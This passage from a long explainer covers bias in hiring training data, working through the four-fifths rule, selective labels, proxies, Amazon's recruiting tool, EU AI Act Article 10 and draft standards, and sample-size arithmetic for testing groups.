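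In 1978, US federal agencies published a rule of thumb for such gaps in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this four-fifths rule, if a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact, which is a disproportionate effect on a group, whether intended or not. Here the ratio is 21 ÷ 27 = 0.78, so the employer's past decisions fail the test.

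They fail narrowly. To pass, the women's rate would have to reach 0.8 × 27% = 21.6%, or 821 invitations, which is 23 more than women received. Even then, managers would have turned away 319 qualified women. The average contact rates in the experiment by Kline and colleagues also pass, with a ratio of 0.92, even though the random assignment of names shows that employers discriminated. A ratio below 0.8 doesn't prove discrimination, because the rule doesn't account for differences in qualifications. It is a reason to look further, as are the results of audits of hiring tools already in use, such as the study Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

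The employer might try to solve the problem by adding women's records. Raising women's share of the file from 38% to the expected 46% would take about 1,482 more applications from women. If the same managers had judged these applications in the same way, they would have invited about 311 of the women. The file would then show about 1,109 invitations for 5,282 women, which is still 21%. That rate is 0.30 × 0.70, which does not depend on the number of women, so adding more such records cannot change it. Giving each existing woman's record more weight fails for the same reason. The enlarged file would match the target population on sex, but a model trained on it would still learn the managers' bias.

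A model trained on these labels can even widen the gap. Suppose it can identify qualified applicants from their applications and has access to their sex. It will score qualified men at about 0.9 and qualified women at about 0.7. If the employer invited everyone who scored above 0.5, it would invite all the qualified applicants and the bias would disappear. But if it ranked the same 10,000 people and invited the top 2,472, as many as the managers did, all 1,860 qualified men would come first, leaving places for only 612 women. The women's invitation rate would fall to 16%, against 30% for men, a ratio of 0.54.

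A real employer would know how many applicants were invited but not how many were qualified, so it couldn't tell whether managers were biased or fewer of the women were qualified. To find out, it would need evidence from outside the file, such as new ratings of old applications by assessors who can't see names or outcomes.

### Selective labels

The employer could predict job performance instead of the managers' opinions of applications, but it has performance records only for the people it hired. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) calls this the problem of selective labels. It also occurs in bail decisions, since a court can observe whether a defendant would reoffend on release only if a judge releases them.

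Chen and colleagues write *Y*\* for the true outcome, such as whether someone would do the job well, and *D* for the decision, which is 1 if the employer hires the person and 0 if not. The label in the file is then

Y = Y\* if D = 1, and missing if D = 0.

Let *t*(*X*) be the model's prediction from an applicant's recorded details, *X*. The developer can measure how often the model is wrong about people the employer hired:

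P(Y\* ≠ t(X) | D = 1)

But the employer will use the model on all applicants, for whom the error rate is P(Y\* ≠ t(X)). The two rates generally differ because employers try to hire people who will perform well, so the people hired are not typical applicants. In lending, studies cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) found that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented both the accuracy and the fairness of models for all applicants.

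Selective labels can even make a group that faced discrimination look stronger. Suppose the interviewers demanded more of women than of men. The women they hired would tend to be stronger than the men they hired, so the performance records would make women look like better prospects. The records would omit the capable women whom the interviewers rejected. In the invented file, the 342 qualified women and 186 qualified men who got no interview invitation have no interview scores or performance ratings.

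A statistician can sometimes correct for this by using the performance of people the employer hired to estimate how similar people it rejected would have performed. Chen and colleagues say this requires that the data include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and that every kind of applicant had some chance of being hired. An interviewer's unrecorded impression breaks the first condition. The second fails if managers never hired anyone without a degree, because the performance records then contain no one comparable to applicants without one. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records omit nothing relevant. When the decision-maker saw information that the records lack, the data may support only a range of possible answers,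 as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows for certain measures of error.

Li and colleagues studied the problem in the records of a Fortune 500 firm recruiting for consulting, financial analysis and data science. They trained a conventional model to predict whether an applicant, if interviewed, would receive and accept an offer. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the people the firm's recruiters chose to interview, but only 4.2% of those the model selected. The model selected a larger share of women than the recruiters did.

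The researchers also built a model that favours applicants of kinds that are rare in the past data. When two applicants had the same predicted chance of being hired, it ranked the one with the more uncertain prediction higher. Each interview then added a hiring outcome of a kind that the data lacked. This model raised the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees to 24.3%. Li and colleagues estimated that 27% of the applicants it selected would have been hired, compared with 32% for the conventional model and 10% for the recruiters.

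These estimates also face the selective-labels problem, because many of the selected applicants were never interviewed. Li and colleagues filled the gaps with the results of similar applicants who were. They could partly check this approach because the firm assigned applications to screeners at random, and some screeners were stricter than others. If screeners had noticed signs of talent that the records omit, the people chosen by strict screeners should have done better at interview, but they did not. The estimates are also limited because "hired" is a decision by the firm, and performance ratings and promotions were available for only a small subset of the people it hired.

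### Proxies in personnel data

An employer worried about discrimination might delete the column for sex before training. In the invented file, this would work if no other column were related to sex, because the model could no longer tell qualified men from qualified women. It would give them all the same score, 2,472 ÷ 3,000, or about 0.82.

Suppose the file also shows whether someone has worked part-time, as half the qualified women and a tenth of the qualified men have. The managers ignored part-time work and reacted only to sex.

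| Qualified applicants | Women | Men | Invited | Invitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have worked part-time | 570 | 186 | 566 | 0.75 |
| Have not | 570 | 1,674 | 1,906 | 0.85 |

A model trained without the sex column will give part-time workers a lower score because more of them are women. The average score is about 0.80 for qualified women and 0.84 for qualified men, so this single, fairly weak proxy has restored a fifth of the original gap of 0.20. Further proxies could restore more. Some men also score lower now because they have worked part-time.

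Real personnel files contain many possible proxies. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* names postcodes, surnames and language preference as proxies for race or national origin. Details that seem harmless on their own can reveal a lot when combined. Raub cites a study that used people's Facebook likes to tell men from women with 93% accuracy, and African American from white users with 95% accuracy.

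A résumé's wording can also reveal the applicant's gender. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes an experiment in which six language models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with a gender assigned at random. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier still identified it with 81% accuracy. Résumés that people write themselves may reveal more or less than these did.

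A model that could work out someone's sex will not necessarily use that information. In the example, the proxy matters because the managers' decisions differed by sex. Removing the sensitive columns may also change little for some groups. When Li and colleagues withheld race, ethnicity and gender from their models, the models still selected larger shares of Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had.

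### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known hiring model that learned from past records is Amazon's, described in the Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). The report is based on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people built programs to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team created 500 models for particular jobs and locations and taught them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past résumés. The models were trained on résumés submitted to Amazon over ten years, most of them from men.

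By 2015, Amazon had realised that its system was not rating candidates for software developer and other technical posts in a gender-neutral way. The system marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to treat these terms neutrally, but other proxies for gender could remain. One source said the system favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

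The project also failed for reasons other than bias. The sources said the tool often recommended unqualified people and that its results were almost random. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

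A shortage of women in the data would not necessarily explain the penalty, although people often cite the case as proof that such a shortage causes bias. If Amazon had accepted the few women and the many men at the same rate, a model trained to predict acceptance would have gained no accuracy by marking down the word "women's". Dastin does not report which label the models learned to predict. They may have learned from decisions that favoured men, in which case more résumés from women would not have helped. They may instead have rated applicants by their resemblance to earlier ones. Words typical of women would then have lowered the score even if no recruiter had ever discriminated, and more résumés from women would have helped.

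## Why a dataset is presumed biased, and who must prove otherwise

An employer cannot tell from its own records whether past managers judged applicants fairly, and a developer cannot tell from web text alone how exaggerated it is. Both must still decide whether to train a model on the data they have. One cautious rule is to presume that human-generated data are biased for the intended use until evidence shows that they are good enough for it. This presumption determines what to do with untested data and who must test them.

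### What the presumption claims

Someone can presume that the invented employer's 10,000 applications are biased without believing that its recruiters were prejudiced, just as a criminal court presumes that a defendant is innocent without believing that most defendants are. The presumption only means that the employer must not train a screening tool on the file until it has evidence that the file is suitable. An absence of complaints does not count as evidence, because rejected applicants rarely learn enough to complain.

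This rule assigns the burden of proof, which is different from claiming that bias is common. *Human Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Andersen, 2018), published by the digital rights organisation Access Now, makes the second claim. It calls biased data "the rule rather than the exception" because people produce data and pass their biases on to it. That supports the presumption of bias but does not establish who must disprove it. Guidance by Leslie (2019), quoted in *Data fairness and bias*, comes closer by making designers and users responsible for ensuring that training data are representative and accurate. A draft European standard on bias comes closest. According to *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026), the draft requires a developer to show that a system is acceptable and allows nobody to presume that it is.

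Andersen's reason is too broad to justify treating all data alike. The salaries a human payroll clerk enters may be accurate enough to forecast next year's wage bill. Experiments on particular kinds of record give a better reason for suspicion. In some, employers replied less often to applicants with Black names. The presumption is therefore stronger for interview decisions than for dates of birth.

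A dataset does not have to be free of bias to pass, since any real file differs from its target population in some respect. Danish Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) says that AI will "almost inevitably" reflect human bias, and recommends managing unwanted biases instead of trying to eliminate every one. A developer can set an acceptance margin, the largest departure from the target at which the dataset still passes. If the employer requires the share of women to be within three percentage points of the expected 46%, its file fails at 38%, but a file at 44% would pass. The margin has to be fixed before testing, because an employer that looked at its file first could choose a margin of ten points and pass.

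Another objection is that data are not faulty if they accurately describe an unequal world. Meta used a similar argument to defend how Facebook distributes job advertisements. Napolitano recounts that the campaign group Global Witness placed advertisements in France without targeting either sex. Facebook showed the advertisement for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and the advertisement for mechanics to women 6% of the time. Meta told the French equalities regulator that its algorithms identify the people most interested in an advertisement, much as a sports brand chooses to advertise in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one. The regulator found the system discriminatory in October 2025, as the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had that February.

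Even if Meta's data accurately predict who will click, as it claims, they may be unsuitable for deciding who hears about a job. Evidence of accuracy can rebut the claim that the data contain errors, but to show that they suit this use, the developer must also justify the system's aim.

### Why the burden falls on the developer

The share of hiring records that are biased is unknown. The 23 of 108 companies that Kline, Rose and Walters identified are probably an undercount, because the experiment tested only the first stage of hiring, but this result does not show that most companies have biased records. Even if bias were less common than Andersen suggests, the presumption could be justified by who is harmed by a mistake.

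Let *p* be the probability that a dataset is biased, *H* the harm from using a biased one and *L* the loss from refusing a sound one. Using the dataset is better than refusing it, on average, only if

p × H < (1 − p) × L, or equivalently L ÷ H > p ÷ (1 − p).

If *p* is 0.8, the right-hand side is 4, so using the dataset untested makes sense only if refusing a sound dataset would do at least four times as much harm as using a biased one. If *p* is 0.2, the right-hand side is a quarter, but going ahead untested could still be a mistake if using a biased dataset would do more than four times as much harm as refusing a sound one.

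The developer bears most of *L*, such as delay and lost savings, while applicants bear much of *H*. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore use datasets that it would reject if it also bore the applicants' losses. The applicants did not choose the data and can usually avoid the tool only by not applying.

The developer can also test the data more easily than anyone else, because it has all 10,000 applications and can ask the people who collected them how they did so. A rejected applicant knows about only one decision, which is not enough to calculate an invitation rate. Cases come to light only when someone looks for them. Napolitano notes that the Facebook case began with a campaign group's investigation, and that the EU's Court of Justice heard a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, because a person refused a loan had contested the refusal.

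Testing may still be expensive for a small developer, and a small dataset makes the results less certain. In a file of 200 applications, chance alone can easily move the share of women by seven percentage points in either direction, compared with about one point in a file of 10,000. A small firm may therefore be unable to show that its data are within a three-point margin even if they are. This is a real disadvantage, but an applicant wrongly rejected by a small firm is harmed as much as one wrongly rejected by a large firm. The small firm could combine its evidence with that of similar employers, or limit the tool to a task where mistakes matter less. It could also buy a tool from a vendor, which would have the training data and be better placed to test them.

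Defenders of hiring tools also point out that the human decisions they replace are biased. Andersen says the industry sells these tools as a way to remove human bias, but warns that many may repeat it because developers train them on past "successful" employees. A model trained on the invented file could do either, depending on how the employer uses its scores. If the employer refuses the dataset and changes nothing else, managers with the same habits will keep overlooking 342 qualified women in every 10,000 applications like these.

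So refusing a dataset has a downside, and it is fairer to compare a tool with current practice than with perfection. But the employer needs to test the tool to find out whether it would do better than the managers. Testing first also matters because a popular hiring tool can repeat the same mistake at every company that uses it, so it can affect more applicants than one prejudiced recruiter. Andersen calculates that even a face recognition system with 99.9% accuracy would have misidentified 75,900 of the estimated 75.9 million people who arrived in the United States in 2016.

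### How much a passed test should count

If most datasets of some kind are biased, one that passes a test may still be more likely biased than not. Suppose that 80% are biased by more than the acceptance margin, and that a test catches 70% of the biased ones and passes 90% of the sound ones. These figures are invented. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a dataset is biased even though it passed is

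(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.24 ÷ 0.42 = 0.57.

The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 datasets.

| | Biased | Sound | Share biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Passed one test | 240 | 180 | 57% |
| Passed two independent tests | 72 | 162 | 31% |
| Passed three independent tests | 22 | 146 | 13% |

A failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. Of the 580 datasets that fail the first test, 560 (97%) are biased.

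Repeated tests are quicker to calculate using odds. The odds of bias start at 800 to 200, or 4. A biased dataset passes with probability 0.3 and a sound one with probability 0.9, so each pass multiplies the odds by 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or one third. The odds fall to 4/3 after one pass and 4/9 after two. They are also the right-hand side of the comparison of harm and loss above, so after two passes, using the dataset is justified only if the harm from using a biased one is less than 9/4, or 2.25, times the loss from refusing a sound one.

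Extra tests also reject more sound datasets. In this example, 38 of the 200 sound datasets fail at least one of two tests, and 54 fail at least one of three. One better test can be more useful than two weak ones. If a test caught 95% of biased datasets and passed 90% of sound ones, passing it would reduce a dataset's probability of bias from 80% to 18%.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that a biased dataset that passes the first is no more likely than any other biased dataset to pass the second. Running the same test on the same file twice would leave the probability at 57%. Two different tests can also miss the same fault. If the employer compared first the sex and then the age of its applicants with outside figures, neither test would reveal that managers had rejected qualified women. If the second test caught only 35% of the biased datasets that the first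 had missed, a dataset that passed both would have a 49% probability of bias instead of 31%. A comparison with population figures followed by a fresh review of old decisions is a better pair, because the two tests detect different faults.

The answer also depends on the starting figure.

| Share biased before testing | After one pass | After two independent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 68% |
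| 80% | 57% | 31% |
| 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 20% | 8% | 3% |

Someone who starts out 100% certain that a dataset is biased will stay certain whatever the tests find, so the objection that no dataset could ever pass applies to them. The starting probability also depends on the acceptance margin, since a stricter margin makes more datasets count as biased. Statisticians can build the presumption of bias into the test by using an equivalence test, which passes a dataset only if the data show that it departs from the target by less than the margin.

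### The opposite starting point in American employment law

US employment law presumes that employers have not discriminated. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on discrimination at work, the employee generally must prove otherwise. Hall and Areheart (2024), in *The Bias Presumption*, argue that Congress should reverse this. Under their proposal, if an employee from a protected group suffered an adverse decision and established an initial case, the law would presume discrimination and the employer would have to rebut it.

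Hall and Areheart compare the employee to a criminal defendant. The prosecution has most of the power and resources in a criminal trial, so the law makes it prove its case. The employer likewise has more money and control in an employment dispute, but the employee has to provide the proof. They report that the federal agency responsible for these complaints resolved more than 90,000 in fiscal year 2018, and that only 13% of complainants received any relief, mostly through settlements.

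The low success rate could reflect weak complaints rather than courts missing discrimination. Evidence that most people have discriminatory tendencies also does not show that most decisions against employees are discriminatory. The argument about resources does not depend on either figure, and it applies equally to a developer and the people its system will judge.

A presumption of bias is easier to justify for a dataset than for an employer in court. The employer would have to show what did or did not influence a past decision, often long afterwards, and could be held liable if it failed. A developer only has to show that measured departures are within a stated margin, and if it fails, it can correct the data or choose another source before anyone is harmed. One objection that Hall and Areheart anticipate, that their proposal would lead employers to adopt quotas in practice, also applies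 to datasets. A developer could add women's applications until they made up 46% of the file, leaving the managers' biased decisions unchanged.

Title VII covers hiring whether or not an employer uses software, but it does not require anyone to test a dataset before training. New York City goes further for some hiring tools with Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, which requires employers that use them to have an independent bias audit from the past year. The audit compares the tool's selection rates or scores by sex and by race or ethnicity, but does not examine its training data. Federal policy moved in the other direction in April 2025, when an executive order directed agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, another name for adverse impact.

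### The legal duty in Article 10 of the EU's AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, broadly the companies that develop them, to ensure data quality. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including employment, education and credit. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Under that text, the data used to train, validate and test a system must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for its intended purpose, and must be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible".

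The Commission's original proposal would have required data to be representative, free of errors and complete, without qualification, which hardly any real dataset could achieve. The final text requires data to be "sufficiently" representative, but gives no figure for what is sufficient. It requires data to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible". Read literally, this means that a provider who has done everything possible could comply with data that still contain many errors. The Commission's own summary of the article, which it warns is not legally binding, omits both qualifiers and says that datasets must be "representative, and free of errors".

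Article 10 also requires providers to consider where the data came from, how people labelled them and what they are supposed to measure. Providers must look for biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against any they find. They must also identify gaps in the data, and the data must suit the place and setting where people will use the system.

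If the invented employer built its tool in the EU, it would have to consider whether a dataset with 38% women is sufficiently representative when it expects 46%. It would also have to examine the labels, because the Act's introductory text, as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, expressly includes them in the data. A search for clerical errors would find nothing wrong, since "not invited" correctly records what managers did. But the duty to examine the data for possible biases should lead the employer to ask why managers invited 27% of men and 21% of women.

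The Act requires providers to prepare technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, so it is not enough that nobody has found a fault. In this respect, the Act has the same effect as a presumption that a dataset is biased, though it does not state one. However, most of the systems listed in Annex III need no outside audit before use, as Napolitano points out, so the provider usually decides for itself whether it has proved that its data are good enough.

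### The 2026 amendment

These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. According to the regulation, technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and keeping the original date could have made compliance much more expensive.

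Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A vendor that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version without meeting Article 10. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

The amendment also lets smaller companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation and scale their quality management procedures to their size. The regulation still requires the same rigour and level of protection, so a small provider has less paperwork but needs equally good evidence. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. The simplified form supports this view in one respect, because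 it does not help a firm whose dataset is too small to test precisely.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To compare how a dataset treats ethnic groups, a developer needs to know or estimate people's ethnicity. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so the hypothetical employer could compare men with women under the ordinary rules but would need a specific legal basis to compare ethnic groups.

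The 2026 amendment provides one in a new Article 4a, which replaces and widens a provision formerly in Article 10. A provider of a high-risk system may use special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. It must also control who has access, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

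The old provision covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, under the same safeguards, if the bias could seriously affect people. It does not require this wider group to look for bias. Article 4a already applies, unlike the rest of the data rules, so a company building a hiring tool does not have to wait until December 2027 to test for ethnic bias.

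The safeguards may make independent checks harder. If a provider cannot share the sensitive data, an outside auditor may be unable to repeat its analysis, and after deletion the provider may be unable to repeat it either. The conditions are also hard to turn into a procedure. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025), the convenor of the working group that drafts the data standards explained that the group was not then standardising the earlier version of this rule because it was a permission, not a requirement, and the group lacked established practice to draw on. Davenport asked how anyone could standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary".

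### The draft European standards

Standards are supposed to supply the detail Article 10 leaves out. Once the EU's Official Journal has listed a standard under the Act, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" shifts the burden of proof from the company, which would otherwise have to show in its own way that its data are good enough, to anyone who claims they are not. The protection Article 10 offers will therefore depend heavily on how demanding the standards are.

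The first listing, on 14 October 2026, was for a standard on quality management. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft, as the "pr" in its name indicates. Public comment opened in October, and DIN, the German standards body, published the text as a draft in November. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the draft covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and bias that comes from the algorithm's design.

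Under the draft, as Napolitano describes it, a provider would have to identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. For each risk, the provider would have to choose a measure of bias, justify the choice and set tolerances before testing. It would record all this in a "bias profile" within the technical documentation. The draft would require tests of the data and the system's output, but only recommend tests of what happens to people in practice.

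The invented employer might identify a risk that its tool would overlook qualified women. It could compare the shares of qualified men and qualified women invited, and tolerate a difference of up to five percentage points. Once independent assessors had established who was qualified, the past decisions would clearly fail, because the employer invited 90% of qualified men and 70% of qualified women, a gap of 20 points. But the provider chooses the tolerance, and an employer that could justify 25 points would pass. Fixing the figure in advance prevents a company from adjusting it to suit the results, but the company can still choose a lenient one.

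Outsiders will have little chance to object to such choices. Napolitano notes that only the provider and the authorities would see the bias profile, and that people affected by a system have no right to know in advance which measure or tolerance the provider chose. The 2026 amendment lets public bodies that enforce equality law, but not rejected applicants, examine these choices by obtaining documentation through the authority that supervises the system.

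A second draft, prEN 18284, covers the quality of datasets more generally. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* says the draft defines measures and methods for assessing whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. An outline that Davenport presented in June 2025 had separate parts for raw data and labels, and covered how datasets are maintained and eventually retired. The outline of the bias standard at that time included a section on measures of bias, which Davenport had marked "help welcomed".

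The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent. Members of the public can comment on a draft standard through their national standards organisation without joining it, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). This may be the best opportunity for people whom hiring tools will assess to argue about what "sufficiently representative" should mean.

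## Stating what the dataset must represent and tracing where it came from

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires data to be "sufficiently representative" but gives no figure, so the developer has to choose one. The developer should do this before anyone examines the data, in a written specification of what the dataset must represent. The developer can then trace where the records came from and which ones went missing along the way.

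### A specification written before anyone looks

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, advises developers to start with the system's purpose and work out what information it needs. Its non-binding guide to Article 10 gives the example of an invented company that wants software to help decide which employees to promote. If the company trained the software on records of managers from 1900 to 2000, nearly all the successful examples would be men. AESIA points out that such records may contain no errors. They are unsuitable because the company wants to promote people today, and a specification makes that explicit.

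The invented employer with 10,000 past applications might write the following.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Use | Rank applicants for interview by how likely they are to be qualified, not by how likely past managers were to invite them |
| Target population | Everyone who applies for the employer's office and technical posts |
| Place and period | One country, 2027 and 2028, with no training records more than five years old |
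| Groups | Women and men, three age bands, and each combination of the two |
| Variables that matter | Occupation, qualifications, years of experience, part-time work |
| Reference data | A national labour survey that covers the same occupations |
| Acceptance margins | Share of women within three percentage points of the expected 46%; invitation rates for qualified men and qualified women within five points of each other |

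To follow the first row, the employer will need independent assessments of at least some applications to establish which applicants were qualified. In health, *Training and test data specification* (2023), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives similar advice in its guidelines for writing technical requirements for datasets.

*Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), asks developers to set requirements for a test of representativeness before choosing the test, so that they do not end up justifying a convenient result. The same reasoning applies to margins. An employer that already knows its file is 38% women can ask someone who has not seen the file to set the margins. It should also record the date and the reason for any later change.

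### A target for each characteristic

Under EASA's aviation guidance, a developer lists the operating conditions that matter, such as altitude and time of day, and gives each a range, which may depend on the value of another condition. Specialists then review the list. EASA also expects developers to verify that the data follow "the right distribution", meaning that each condition appears as often as it should. Without this check, a dataset with one night flight and 9,999 daytime flights could pass because it includes both night and day.

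The guidance does not explain how to find that distribution. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, proposes an order of preference. Developers use real-world data if they have them, and otherwise data from a suitable simulation. If they have neither, they make a physically reasonable assumption, such as a uniform distribution, or turn to experts and existing standards. If none of these works, they mark the condition as undefined and investigate further. They document the source and the reasons for each target.

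Aviation rules are still changing. EASA has proposed a third issue of the concept paper and, in response to the AI Act, detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

An employer copying the first step needs a target from outside the file, for example from a labour survey, adjusted for any planned change in recruitment. Its own past applications are the most obvious real-world data, but they make up the file, so a target taken from them would be 38% women and the file would match it perfectly.

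The target may also be wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that the conditions a system is designed for can differ from those it meets in use, so there is some doubt about whether the data are adequate. Suppose 49% of future applicants turn out to be women. A file with 44% women is within three points of the 46% forecast but five points below the true figure. The employer can allow for this by setting a plausible range, such as 43% to 49%, and checking whether the file passes at both ends.

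Separate targets for sex and occupation would not reveal a shortage of women in technical posts, but setting a target for every combination of characteristics soon becomes unmanageable. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) suggests a compromise for systems that detect obstacles on railway tracks. The developer specifies how common each condition is and describes only the important links between conditions, such as warmer weather in summer, and an algorithm then works out the combinations. The employer could likewise set a target for women within each occupation and leave unrelated characteristics separate.

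### Matching the population or equalising the groups

The specification must also state whether groups should appear in proportion to the target population or in equal numbers. The answer can differ between training and test data.

Wiesbrock gives an example of a test set with the wrong proportions. An image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Both testers could have reached this figure by weighting their cat and dog results by the real proportions. A test set can therefore contain equal groups if the developer knows the true shares and weights the overall result by them.

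The census experiments by Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard showed that training data involve a trade-off between accuracy in the population sampled and accuracy elsewhere. Besides the miniature of California and the sample that favoured unusual people, they tried a third method, which favours sets of people who differ from one another. The last column below converts their measure of racial diversity into the number of equally large groups that would be just as diverse. The maximum is 9 because the census data have nine racial categories.

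| Training sample | Prediction error in California | Disparity in predicted income | Equivalent number of equal racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miniature | 0.792 | 0.240 | 3.3 |
| People who differ from one another | 0.799 | 0.214 | 7.0 |
| People unusual in the data | 0.832 | 0.164 | 6.2 |

The third method lost little accuracy but also reduced the disparity less. It produced the most even mix of racial groups but not the smallest disparity, so evening out the groups does not by itself explain the improvement. None of the samples had exactly equal groups, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about the effect of equal group sizes.

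More data of the same kind barely helped. A model trained on data from all 156,532 available Californians had an error of 0.791, almost the same as one trained on a proportional sample a fifth of that size. A more complex model might have gained more from the extra data. In a case like this, a developer with a limited budget would do better to collect data from more people in small groups than to add records in the same proportions.

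Samples designed for coverage are poor sources of ordinary facts about the population. The distribution of weekly working hours in the sample of unusual people was 3.7 hours away from California's, measured by how far values would have to move to make the two match, while the miniature's was less than 0.1 hours away.

Proportional training data suit the invented employer if future applicants will resemble the specified population and the aim is the lowest average error. Adding extra records from small groups makes sense if the model would otherwise have too few to learn from, or if the employer may later use the tool elsewhere.

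### How many records each group needs

To find out how often a tool is wrong for a group, a developer needs enough test records from that group. If the true error rate is *p* and the developer tests *n* randomly chosen members, the measured rate will typically differ from *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), the standard error. Multiplying this by *z*, which is 1.96 for 95% confidence, gives the margin of error, *e*. Solving for *n* gives

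n = z²p(1 − p) ÷ e².

The error rate *p* is unknown before the test. Setting it at 0.5 gives the largest possible *n*, so the sample will be big enough whatever *p* turns out to be. For a margin of five percentage points, *n* is 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² = 384.2, which rounds up to 385 records. A margin of three points requires 1,068.

These numbers apply to each group, not to the whole dataset. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample needs about 38,500 records to contain 385 of its members on average. About half of such samples would have fewer than 385, and a 95% chance of reaching 385 would require roughly 42,000 records.

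Deliberately recruiting members of the group is usually cheaper. The next table compares three ways to build a test set of 2,000 people when one group makes up 1% of the population. The margins are in percentage points, and the overall result is weighted by each group's true share of the population.

| Design | Members of the small group | Margin for the small group | Margin for everyone else | Margin overall |
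|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 20 | ±22 | ±2.2 | ±2.2 |
| Small group raised to 385 | 385 | ±5.0 | ±2.4 | ±2.4 |
| Equal groups | 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±3.1 | ±3.1 |

Raising the small group to 385 makes its result far more precise, with very little loss of precision elsewhere. Making the groups equal in size improves the small group's result further but makes the overall figure less precise.

The 385 must also be people to whom the error applies, so the employer needs 385 qualified women to measure how often its tool overlooks qualified women. Since 30% of the women in its file are qualified, it would have to assess about 1,284 women. If the employer set aside a random fifth of the file for testing, it would have 760 women, about 228 of them qualified, and a margin of error of 6.5 percentage points.

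Comparing two groups takes more records because both error rates are uncertain. With 385 people in each group, the margin for the difference is about seven percentage points, and reducing it to five takes 769 in each. The formula covers only random sampling error, not error from skewed selection or wrong labels, and it can't be used to work out how many records a model needs for training.

### Following the records back to their source

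Every stage between collecting records and training a model can remove some of them, and may remove a larger share from one group than from others. Counting each group after every stage is a simple way to check. Suppose the invented employer discovers that its 10,000 applications remain from an original 12,000.

| Stage | Men | Women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications received | 7,000 | 5,000 | 41.7% |
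| After staff removed duplicates | 6,790 | 4,850 | 41.7% |
| After the move to a new computer system | 6,520 | 4,560 | 41.2% |
| After staff deleted records with gaps in employment dates | 6,200 | 3,800 | 38.0% |

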